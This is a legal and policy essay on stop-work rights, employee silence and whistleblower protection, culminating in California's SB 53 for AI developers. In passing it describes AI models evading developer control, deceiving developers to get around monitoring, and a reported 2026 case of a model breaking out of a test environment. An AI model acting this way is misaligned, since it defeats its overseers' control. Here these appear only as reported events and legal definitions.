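The 46 percent were answering a question about reports and describing colleagues, not necessarily themselves, so the figure doesn't show that nearly half the crew would have been too frightened to halt the work. The reviewers also judged the rig "relatively strong" in many of the core aspects of safety management. That makes the result more worrying for other companies, because the fear existed at a workplace that had done much of what a safety consultant would recommend. BP and Transocean both had policies that let anyone on the rig stop unsafe work.

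Fear doesn't seem to explain the decisions on the night of the explosion, though. The crew had to test whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They released the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it built up again, which would suggest a leak. It built up repeatedly, reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to the commission, an experienced member of the drilling crew put this down to a harmless "bladder effect". BP's supervisors then had the crew repeat the test on a different pipe. No fluid flowed from that pipe, so they accepted that the well was sealed, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

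A worker who believed that explanation had no reason to use his stop-work authority. Anyone with doubts would have had to challenge a respected colleague and two supervisors based on his own reading of a confusing test. Regulators added the offshore stop-work rule in 2013. Its promise of no reprisals would have helped with the fear that the survey recorded, but it would have done little for a crew that had convinced itself there was no danger.

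### Why people with authority keep quiet

Detert and Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company for *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007). About half of the company's employees felt it wasn't safe to speak up, despite its ombudsman and grievance procedures. Many of them couldn't point to anyone who had been punished, and relied on stories about people who had said the wrong thing and were soon gone. Anti-retaliation laws can't do much about such stories, because there may have been no actual retaliation to bring a case over.

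A Swedish safety representative in waste collection told Wrangborg that managers and the personnel department were trying to get him dismissed merely for pointing things out. In focus groups commissioned by Arbetsmiljöverket, participants from LO's unions said that fear of falling out with the boss and with colleagues discouraged people from taking the role, and that others saw representatives as troublemakers. Workers without a permanent contract had more to fear, because an employer could decline to renew their contract instead of dismissing them.

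People also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees and found that 85 percent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. A quarter gave futility as a reason, and 22.5 percent mentioned retaliation or punishment. The most common reason, given by 30 percent, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, and 27.5 percent worried about damaging a relationship. With 40 people, the gap between futility and retaliation is a single interview, so the ranking means little. But if these answers are typical, a law that removed every risk of formal punishment would leave most of the reasons for silence.

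The power to halt work counters the feeling that speaking up is futile better than a reporting channel does, because halting work has an immediate effect. How long that effect lasts depends on who controls the restart. A rig worker may see little point in stopping a job if he expects the person with ultimate work authority to overrule him within ten minutes. A Norwegian representative doesn't have that worry.

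Uncertainty is harder for any law to remove. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) describes unspoken rules that employees carry from job to job. One is that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a ready solution, and an engineer with an ambiguous alert and a one in five chance of being right has neither.

An employee's uncertainty can cancel out her protection from blame. Suppose she sees a one-in-five chance that an alert signals real danger. Without protection, stopping work is worthwhile for her only if the credit for catching a real danger is at least four times the blame for a false alarm. If the law and company policy cut that blame by three-quarters, the credit only has to equal the original blame. But if she sees eleven colleagues ignoring the same alert and lowers her estimate to one in twenty, she expects nineteen false alarms for every real danger.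 Even with the reduced blame, the credit would have to be nearly five times the original blame, so she is less likely to act than she was at one in five with no protection.

The other unspoken rules in the 2011 study are mostly about deference. Employees believed that they shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others or go over the boss's head, and that criticising a project might offend the manager who created it. Halting work breaks several of these rules at once, because it amounts to saying publicly that whoever approved the work was wrong.

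Raemer and colleagues (2016) tested whether training could overcome such obstacles in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*. They randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something the participant should have challenged. The trial found no evidence that those who had already taken the workshop spoke up more than those who hadn't.

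A group of 71 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a single workshop is a weak way to change habits formed over a career. In the discussions afterwards, the obstacles participants mentioned most often were uncertainty about the problem, assumptions about other people on the team, how well they knew the person, respect for that person's experience, and the repercussions they expected. The participants were fully qualified doctors in a simulation, where no patient could be harmed and no surgeon could damage their careers. Even a law that fully prevented retaliation would have left most of the obstacles other than fear of repercussions in place.

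It helped participants to have a second opinion, to know what would happen if they spoke up, and to have set wording to use. An AI developer could provide all three more easily than it could change its culture. It could name a colleague outside the project whom engineers can phone at any hour. It could also list in advance the alerts that justify a halt, such as unexplained traffic from a training run to an outside address. An engineer would then only have to check whether an alert was on the list, and if a manager objected, she could point to the company's own rule.

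An official role may help for the same reason. A representative who halts a job is doing what her colleagues or her union chose her to do, so the act looks less like a personal accusation against the manager. In the transport union's survey, 83 percent of representatives felt supported by their colleagues.

### Mistaken and tactical halts

Employers have a serious objection to these powers. An employee who can stop an operation while the company bears the loss has less reason to check first. Employees could also halt work for reasons other than safety. A union in a pay dispute might claim there are dangers at the busiest time of the year, or an engineer might stop a rival team's training run to free its chips for her own.

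Lawmakers have tried to prevent misuse partly by keeping the power narrow. A Norwegian safety representative may halt work only as far as she thinks necessary, and a Swedish one must first give the employer a chance to act. Written reasons make it easier to expose an invented danger later. In Australia, the employer or the regulator can ask a court or tribunal to disqualify a representative who used a power for an improper purpose, and her immunity depends on good faith. These rules penalize tactical halts but not honest mistakes.

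The guide *Rights at a glance WHS Act* lists Queensland as an exception because the state had removed the power to direct that work stop. Queensland later restored the power, with the requirement for a written notice. This shows that a statutory power is vulnerable to a change of government, although a company policy is even easier to withdraw.

Some safeguards deter honest people too. A worker at an Energy Department site has to consider whether others will later judge her halt justifiable, which brings back the fear that the right to stop work was supposed to remove. A duty to consult a manager can delay a halt by an hour while the danger grows, and an employee who has doubts may keep quiet if the manager sounds confident.

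A quick decision by an outsider limits the cost of a mistaken halt without threatening the person who called it, and leaves little to gain from a tactical halt. If an inspector had ruled on the engineer's halt within 24 hours, as a Swedish inspector often would, a false alarm would have cost $1.5 million instead of $3 million. The halt would then have been worthwhile if there was a one-in-five chance of an escape causing more than $7.5 million in damage, half the earlier figure.

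This works well for a scaffold, because an inspector can judge it by looking. The investigation of the engineer's alert took 48 hours, so a reviewer who had to rule after 24 might not yet know whether the model had escaped. Employers would probably want work to resume in that case, since nobody had proved a danger. But if there were still a one in five chance that the model had escaped, halting the run for another 24 hours would cost $1.5 million and would be worth it if an escape would do more than $7.5 million in harm. The reviewer would have the same kind of reason to keep the run halted as the engineer had to halt it.

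## How a retaliation claim is won or lost

An employee fired for stopping a dangerous operation has to find a statute that protects what she did and bring a claim under it. Whether she wins depends less on the danger than on deadlines, what her managers knew, why they acted, and which side has to prove each point.

Suppose the example engineer emails her director at 2 a.m. to warn that the model may be accessing external systems, and stops the run a minute later. The alarm proves false, and five weeks later the company dismisses her. Suppose also that some law protects her email, though this is far from certain for warnings about AI.

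### Four things to prove

The law firm Proskauer reprints the points that a federal judge put to a jury in a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud. Most American retaliation claims follow much the same pattern. The employee has to prove that:

1. she did something the law protects;
2. her employer knew about it;
3. her employer took action against her, such as dismissal;
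4. the protected act contributed to that action.

A false alarm doesn't necessarily defeat the first point. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of what an employee reasonably believes to be fraud, so an honest mistake can still qualify. Under a similarly worded law, the engineer's email would stay protected even after investigators found the mislabelled server, but her command to stop the run might never have been protected.

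The second point creates a problem for anyone who reports anonymously. An employer that doesn't know who sent a warning can't have punished her for it, so anonymity protects her from retaliation but can leave her without proof if she is later punished. The engineer's name is on both the email and the shutdown command, which helps her prove that her employer knew what she did but also exposes her to retaliation.

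Dismissal is clearly an adverse action, and Sarbanes-Oxley also lists demotion, suspension, threats and harassment. Most disputes are about whether the action was connected to the employee's report, because managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone for reporting.

### Section 11(c) and the aviation model

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids retaliation, but its procedure is one of the weakest in federal law. AIR21, a 2000 aviation law, gives much stronger protection to employees who report air safety violations at airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors.

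| | Section 11(c) | AIR21 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file with OSHA | 30 days | 90 days |
| What the employee must prove about the cause | She would have kept her job but for the protected act | The protected act was a contributing factor |
| What the employer must then prove | Nothing, though it will normally offer another reason | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway |
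| If OSHA finds for the employee | Labor Department lawyers decide whether to sue | OSHA orders reinstatement, which takes effect while the employer appeals |
| If OSHA finds against her | She can ask for a review inside OSHA | She can have a hearing before a Labor Department judge |

If the company dismissed the engineer on June 1, she would have until July 1 to file under section 11(c), or until August 30 under a law modelled on AIR21. OSHA's *How We Investigate Whistleblower Complaints under the OSH Act* (2025) lists late filing among the common reasons for not investigating a complaint. It also says, "You cannot sue on your own," so if the department's lawyers decline a section 11(c) case that OSHA considers justified, the employee can't take it to court herself.

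The rules of proof can reverse the result of a case. Suppose a judge finds that the engineer's email played some part in her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway over the $3 million. Under section 11(c) she loses, because she has to show that she would probably have kept her job without the email, and the chance of that is only 40 percent. Under AIR21 she meets her burden by showing that the email contributed. The company must then show that it is highly probable that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law sets no exact percentage, but 60 is too low, so she wins.

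A company with overwhelming evidence that it acted for another reason wins under either law. AIR21 is better for employees in doubtful cases, which are common when only the manager knows the reason directly.

Reinstatement during an appeal matters because it gets the employee back to work before her skills and contacts fade, but it is hard to enforce. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce such a reinstatement order under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses AIR21's procedure, and the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

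The Teamsters, a union that represents many airline employees, warns in *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* that AIR21 doesn't expressly protect someone who refuses to work because of a suspected safety violation. The law protects people who provide information. If Congress copied it word for word for AI developers, the engineer would have a strong claim if she were punished for her email, but a doubtful one for the halt.

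### *Murray v. UBS*

The contributing-factor test appears in Sarbanes-Oxley and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), in a dozen or so other federal whistleblower laws. Because so many laws use the test, litigants have disputed its meaning, and the longest dispute began with a bond analyst's claim.

Trevor Murray wrote research reports for clients of the Swiss bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that they reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports. Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) recounts that the supervisor told him not to alienate the traders and to write what the business wanted. The supervisor later recommended removing Murray from his post, despite having recently given him a strong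 review. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint.

A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An employee must show that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that his employer bore him ill will. A manager who likes an engineer but dismisses her only because her warnings make the team's work awkward has still retaliated.

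UBS and its supporters argued that without this requirement, innocent employers would be held liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that the law already gives a defence to an employer that would have taken the same action against an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. Congress had deliberately made the test less protective of employers than the alternatives, and the Court saw no reason to change it.

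Murray's victory didn't last. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the same appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled by two votes to one that this was too broad, because the report must help to cause the dismissal. The judges gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. His report affects how the company dismisses him, even if it has nothing to do with the reason.

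That distinction is sound, but it probably decides few cases. Murray cited decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that had used the broader wording, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Second Circuit replied that none of those courts had considered whether the phrase belonged in jury instructions. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to settle the matter, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so the test's exact meaning may still depend on where an employee sues.

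During their deliberations, the jurors asked whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or anyone who had contributed to it, even by thinking "I'm not fighting for him". The judge told them to consider anyone who knew about Murray's complaints and affected the decision because of them. The same question could arise at an AI developer if a manager who resented the engineer's email put her name on a list, and an executive who had never heard of the email then signed her dismissal.

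### California's rules

California's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, whether to a government agency or inside the company. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation. For years, courts disagreed about how an employee had to prove a claim under section 1102.5.

The state's supreme court settled this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in January 2022. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG to a chain of hardware shops. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours customers hadn't ordered, so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson twice reported this to the company's ethics line and told the supervisor he wouldn't do it. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance.

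A federal judge had ruled against Lawson under an older three-step test called *McDonnell Douglas*. The employee first presents basic evidence of retaliation, the employer then states a lawful reason, and the employee has to prove that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one. Lawson couldn't show that PPG had invented his poor sales, but the state supreme court held that he didn't have to. An employee in California need only show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision, even if the employer had other, genuine reasons. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision for lawful reasons alone.

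Since January 2024, SB 497 has made the first step easier for employees. If an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts, including reports covered by section 1102.5, the law presumes retaliation until the employer produces evidence to the contrary. The engineer lost her job 35 days after her email, so the presumption would apply if the email was protected. Murray was dismissed about a month after his second complaint, which would also have been well within the 90 days.

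The presumption mostly saves the employee from having to explain a suspicious date. The employer can rebut it with evidence such as a list of redundancies drawn up before the report. The employer can also avoid it by waiting until day 91 to dismiss the employee. The employee can still pursue the claim without the presumption, and the manager may have left emails that explain the wait.

An employee generally has three years to sue under California's section 1102.5, compared with 30 days to file a complaint under section 11(c), and doesn't need a government lawyer to take the case. The state law is therefore a much better starting point for anyone working in California.

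### When the employer names another reason

UBS said it dismissed Murray as part of a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs (Carrier Management, 2024). Employers in these cases nearly always have such a reason, and it may well be true, because a sizeable company is usually reorganising something and most employees have broken some rule.

Once the employer cites a breach of policy, the dispute shifts from the danger to the employer's motive. The engineer may have spent weeks collecting evidence that the alerts looked alarming, but her employer can accept all of it and reply that it dismissed her because only a director may order a halt. Because she is an at-will employee, a court decides only whether that was the real reason and does not judge whether it was a good one.

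The employee usually has to answer with circumstantial evidence. If four colleagues stopped or restarted runs without approval in the past year and got only a warning, the company will find it hard to explain why she lost her job. It also helps her if she got a good review shortly before the report, if the company's explanation changed over time, or if a manager skipped the normal disciplinary steps. Most of this evidence is in the company's files, and she may not see it until a court orders the company to hand it over.

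Investigators can also accept an employer's reason too quickly. Garrahan, whose memo corrected OSHA's handling of work refusals, described a labourer who sorted solid waste and told his employer that his hands had become infected because of poor protective equipment. When the employer sent him back to the same site, he complained again, and it dismissed him for insubordination. OSHA closed his case, finding that he had done nothing the law protected. Garrahan thought that his refusal to work probably wasn't protected, but that his complaints were. She told investigators to check whether a charge of insubordination was a pretext, as they would with any other reason an employer gave.

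The engineer's case is harder than the labourer's. The labourer complained before his refusal, so an investigator could ask whether the employer had been looking for an excuse to dismiss him. The engineer sent her email only a minute before she stopped the run. If no law protects the halt and the company really did dismiss her for it, its reason isn't a pretext and she loses under section 11(c).

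Under the contributing-factor test, the engineer could still win, because the company would have to show what it would have done to an otherwise identical engineer who stopped the run but warned nobody. Such engineers are rare, since anyone who halts an operation has to explain why. Without a real case for comparison, the company may struggle to produce clear and convincing evidence. Its evidence will be stronger if it once dismissed somebody for shutting down a run by accident, or if its written rules name dismissal as the penalty.

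The employee could also give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. If she expects trouble, she may copy the alert logs to her own laptop to show a lawyer, breaking a confidentiality rule unrelated to the halt. The company can dismiss her for the copying if it finds out, and it may then be unclear whether the copying or the halt was the real motive. Scott Alexander's doubts about the leaking accusations against three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI raise the same question.

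### What happens to 1,000 complaints

After checking that a complaint meets the basic legal requirements, an OSHA investigator asks the employer for its side and lets the employee respond, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey. The investigator may then interview witnesses, review documents and try mediation before writing up a conclusion.

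In the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and docketed 3,352, meaning that it opened them for investigation. The newest breakdown by outcome is older. In 2023, OSHA decided 3,649 docketed cases, of which it dismissed 2,154 and found merit in 23. Employees withdrew 562, settled 868 and took 42 to federal court, which some of the laws allow when OSHA is slow. Applying the 2023 outcomes to the 2025 rate of docketing gives a rough picture of what happens to 1,000 complaints:

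| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Never docketed | 763 |
| Docketed, then dismissed | 140 |
| Docketed, then withdrawn by the employee | 37 |
| Docketed, then settled | 56 |
| Docketed, then moved to federal court | 3 |
| Docketed, then found to have merit | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,000** |

Before rounding, the last figure is closer to 1.5 per 1,000 complaints. Fewer than 6 percent of employees who complain get a settlement or a finding in their favour. Among docketed cases, about 24 percent do, nearly all through settlements.

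These figures don't show how many complaints were justified. Employers with weak cases have good reason to settle, so many of the best claims end before OSHA can find merit in them, though some settlements may have been small payments to end weak claims. Many of the 763 complaints probably concerned matters outside OSHA's powers, and the agency has since changed its online form to redirect such complaints. Others may have come from people who had been treated badly but missed the 30-day filing deadline.

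OSHA has also dismissed cases without investigating them properly. *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020), a report by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, examined complaints from 2010 to 2018 in the region that includes California. FEDweek reported that 72 of the 75 sampled investigations lacked at least one essential element. The report covered only one region, and investigators may have improved since, but a dismissal after an incomplete investigation is poor evidence that nobody retaliated.

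Outcomes don't clearly reflect AIR21's better rules of proof either. According to totals from OSHA's tables for 2018 to 2023, the agency found merit in 2.7 percent of AIR21 cases and 0.8 percent of section 11(c) cases. But with settlements included, employees had a favourable outcome in 19 percent of AIR21 cases and 27 percent of section 11(c) cases. The AIR21 total is only 484 cases, 13 of them with merit, and airline staff may bring different kinds of complaint from warehouse or construction workers. Still, the comparison is a reason not to expect too much from changing the rules of proof alone.

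### How long it takes

The Inspector General's sample included 66 investigations that exceeded the legal limit of 30, 60 or 90 days by an average of 634 days. Nationwide, OSHA took an average of 272 days to decide a complaint in 2018, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

OSHA has since reduced its backlog. It formed special teams to deal with the oldest cases, and the average age of a pending investigation fell from 187 days in 2024 to 151 in 2025. Employees in those cases will wait longer than that for a decision, because the investigations are still open. The agency reduced the backlog even though its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. Its budget request for 2027 would leave it with 76 and move every case outside section 11(c) to a new Office of Civil Rights. OSHA argues that this would let it concentrate on workplace safety, but concedes that a large backlog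 could deter workers from reporting hazards because they fear waiting too long for a result.

An investigation may be only the first stage of a claim. In 2007, appeals to Labor Department judges took about nine months on average, and a further appeal to the department's review board took from 30 days to more than five years, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Those figures are old, but the stages are the same today.

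### What a win is worth

Employees sometimes get their jobs back. A Labor Department judge ordered the railway company CSX to reinstate two workers it had dismissed for reporting safety concerns, and to pay them a total of $453,510, EHS Daily Advisor reported. The usual remedies are reinstatement, back pay, compensation for other harm and legal fees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would double the back pay, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

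The jury awarded Murray $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for other harm, a total of $903,300. The court added nearly $1.77 million for his lawyers, almost twice the jury's award, according to the law firm Miller Nash. He received neither sum at the time because UBS appealed, and the 2025 ruling cancelled both. Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026) reports that a judge ordered a complete retrial in February 2026 and that the two sides settled three weeks later. Murray had been dismissed 14 years earlier.

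His case was unusually long, but a much shorter one could still leave an employee worse off than if she had never made the report. Suppose the engineer earned $400,000 a year, spends a year out of work and then takes a job at $300,000. Courts deduct what she earned elsewhere, so if she wins after three years, she gets $400,000 for the first year and $100,000 for each of the next two, or $600,000 in total. That replaces her lost pay, but not the three years of experience with the newest models or the promotion she might have had.

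Reinstatement has similar limits. The company would have finished the training run long ago, and her old team might no longer exist. If it did, she would work for managers whose emails her lawyer had read aloud in court. Many employees in that position would rather take the money, and a settlement may require them to leave anyway.

A lawsuit can also spread the reputation the engineer is trying to escape. Court filings are public, so an employer that had never heard of the $3 million halt could learn about it by searching for her name.

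## What AI whistleblower law covers, and whether it covers a halt

California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger. It does not protect employees who refuse work or stop it. The engineer who emailed her director and then stopped the training run would be protected for the email only if it met the statute's requirements, and she would need another source of protection for the halt. The other main American and European laws on AI whistleblowing also don't cover refusing or stopping work, although some older employment laws protect refusals.

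### Who SB 53 protects

The whistleblower part of the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
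- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees this definition covers. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out two readings. The broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, because theft of the model weights is a critical safety incident. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only the part of it that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

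The engineer has a good claim to be covered if her job includes watching for signs that a model is leaving its test environment, and a weaker one if she looks after the chips and saw the alerts only because she was on shift. The Act requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice displayed at work or in writing once a year. If the company sent her a written notice and she acknowledged it, she could use it as evidence that the company considered her covered.

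The Act doesn't protect contractors unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. According to LawAI, developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Act also doesn't protect outside companies that evaluate models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

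The law also covered few companies at first. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Companies have trained bigger models since, so the list has probably grown. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

### How large the danger must be

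A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the transparency and safety rules in the rest of SB 53.

A catastrophic risk must reach SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage. The model must also do one of the following:

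- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that reaches outside systems by itself fits the second or third description. LawAI points out that the Act doesn't cover warnings about a model that follows a criminal's instructions to help break into a bank, however much damage the attack might do, because that model fits neither description.

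The engineer's halt was worthwhile if an escape would do more than $15 million of damage, but the Act's damage threshold for catastrophic risk is $1 billion. If she expected damage between those amounts and no danger to people, her warning wouldn't qualify as a report of catastrophic risk. She could be right to stop the run and still have no protection under this part of the Act for saying why.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers low-probability risks, because it requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no minimum probability. Suppose she thinks that one real escape in 60 would cause a billion-dollar disaster. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe that night is then 1 in 300. A company's lawyer would call that remote, even though many safety engineers would call it intolerable.

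In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, conclude that it is unclear whether current American law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. Under SB 53, a covered employee would have needed reason to expect a disaster on the scale the Act covers, or to believe that the company was breaking the Act.

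### The dispute over the threshold

LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 victims unprecedented and contrasts it with New York law, which can protect a warning about significant harm to one person. It expects the threshold to discourage reporting, because nobody can calculate how many people a new kind of failure would hurt. It also objects to the requirement of a single incident, because a model that might kill hundreds of people in different ways and at different times could fall outside the definition.

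Sayidali and colleagues prefer the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which federal law has used for decades to protect government employees. They say courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

One argument for SB 53's approach is that it protects warnings about dangers that break no law, which California's general whistleblower statute doesn't do. LawAI itself credits the Act with this, considers "reasonable cause to believe" a favourable test for employees, and accepts that limiting protection to staff who work on these risks may produce better-informed reports. In the Act's findings, the California Legislature said it wanted to address the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. A defender could add that the state Attorney General's office has limited expertise in AI and couldn't investigate every worry.

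That last argument justifies limiting which reports the Attorney General must handle. It is a poor reason to let a company punish an employee who warns her own director about a danger to 30 people, yet the Act applies the same threshold to internal reports as to reports made to the state. The critics are right to object, and a lower threshold for internal reports would address their objection without sending more cases to the state.

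### Where a report can go

SB 53 protects a report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The engineer emailed her director, who is a permitted recipient. The Act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

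SB 53 doesn't protect a message to a journalist, even if the danger is imminent. It also doesn't protect a warning to the owners of the machines that the model may be reaching. If the alerts showed traffic to a hospital's server, phoning the hospital might do more good than any protected report, but SB 53 wouldn't protect the engineer from retaliation for the call.

Telling the state might not stop the run either. LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if no law has been broken. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it does. A company must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the engineer is right about the escape but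 it has hurt nobody, there may be no critical safety incident to report, unless the model deceived the company to get around its controls.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused in the report. The board can therefore learn about a danger that a manager would rather keep quiet, but the channel is too slow for a run that may already be out of control.

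An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. LawAI notes that an employee with an honest hunch and little evidence can properly submit a report and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her. The Act doesn't expressly forbid the company to try to identify her, and she is easier to identify on a small team.

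### Reporting a broken law under section 1102.5

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) covers every employee, not only those who work on safety, and an employee who reports a violation of law under it doesn't need to foresee 50 victims. SB 53 widened what staff can report under Section 1102.5 by creating new legal duties for AI developers. It also expressly confirms that staff who aren't "covered employees" under SB 53 keep their Section 1102.5 rights.

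The most useful of the new duties requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Breaking a promise in the framework therefore violates state law, so an employee can report that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, even if she can't show that anyone was in danger. LawAI adds that employees can report materially false statements about the framework, missing transparency reports and a failure to report a critical safety incident.

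Section 1102.5 also has protections that SB 53's whistleblower section lacks. It applies when an employer punishes someone because it believes she has reported or may report a violation. Suppose the director fires the engineer the morning after the halt because he expects her to tell the Attorney General that the company ignored its framework. She could have a claim even if she hadn't contacted anyone, provided she had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

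The section also forbids an employer to punish an employee for using these rights in an earlier job. This would help if her next employer learned about her report and demoted her. Whether it would help her get hired is less clear, because the wording protects an "employee". LawAI criticises SB 53 for not protecting relatives, which matters in a region where couples often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 partly fills that gap by forbidding employers to retaliate against an employee because a family member made a protected report.

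Section 1102.5 doesn't apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, so an engineer who sends the Attorney General detailed training logs may have to argue that they contained none. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exclusion, so a covered employee would do better to rely on it where she can.

### Penalties and court orders

A large frontier developer that breaks its framework, makes a false statement about it or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The engineer's halt cost the company $62,500 an hour, which reached $1 million in 16 hours. A company that cared only about money might sometimes prefer to break its framework and risk the penalty.

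The civil penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 is much smaller. The employee receives up to $10,000 for each violation, an amount her halt cost in less than ten minutes. LawAI considers this far too low to deter a large developer, but notes that the employee can also sue for damages. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins under either law.

SB 53 may help her most while a case is going on. A covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation, which could include reinstatement. The court must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The order stays in force during an appeal. This is an improvement, given the long delays in Murray's case and others.

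But the order can't stop the company from dismissing an employee for "conduct that is unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". The company would argue that it dismissed the engineer for the halt, and that the halt was unrelated to her email. She could reply that the two acts were related because they were a minute apart and prompted by the same alerts. If a judge agreed, the order might protect her job temporarily, even though the Act doesn't protect the halt itself.

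### Refusing to break the safety framework

Section 1102.5(c) protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation of law, and it may give staff of large developers a right to refuse dangerous work. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to breach its own framework, so an employee ordered to do something the framework forbids should be able to refuse. This is an inference from the wording of the two statutes, not settled law.

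Suppose the company's framework promises to suspend any run that shows unexplained outside traffic until the safety team has reviewed it. The run crashes because of a hardware fault, and the director orders the engineer to restart it from the latest saved copy, although nobody has reviewed the alerts. She refuses because restarting it would break the promise. Here her refusal keeps the run stopped, at least until somebody else restarts it.

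The argument depends heavily on how the company wrote the framework. Section 1102.5 protects a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation, but the part on refusals doesn't contain those words. It protects refusing to take part in an activity that "would result in a violation". If the framework tells staff to suspend a run when a model has escaped, and the alarm turns out to be false, restarting the run wouldn't have broken a promise. A court might then find that her refusal wasn't protected, however reasonable it looked at the time. If the framework instead tells staff to suspend a run when an alert appears, restarting it without a review would break that promise whether or not the model had escaped.

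A company can avoid this problem by promising very little. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it responds to critical safety incidents and manages risks from using its models internally, but the law doesn't require a rule on stopping training runs. A company can also remove a specific promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework at all.

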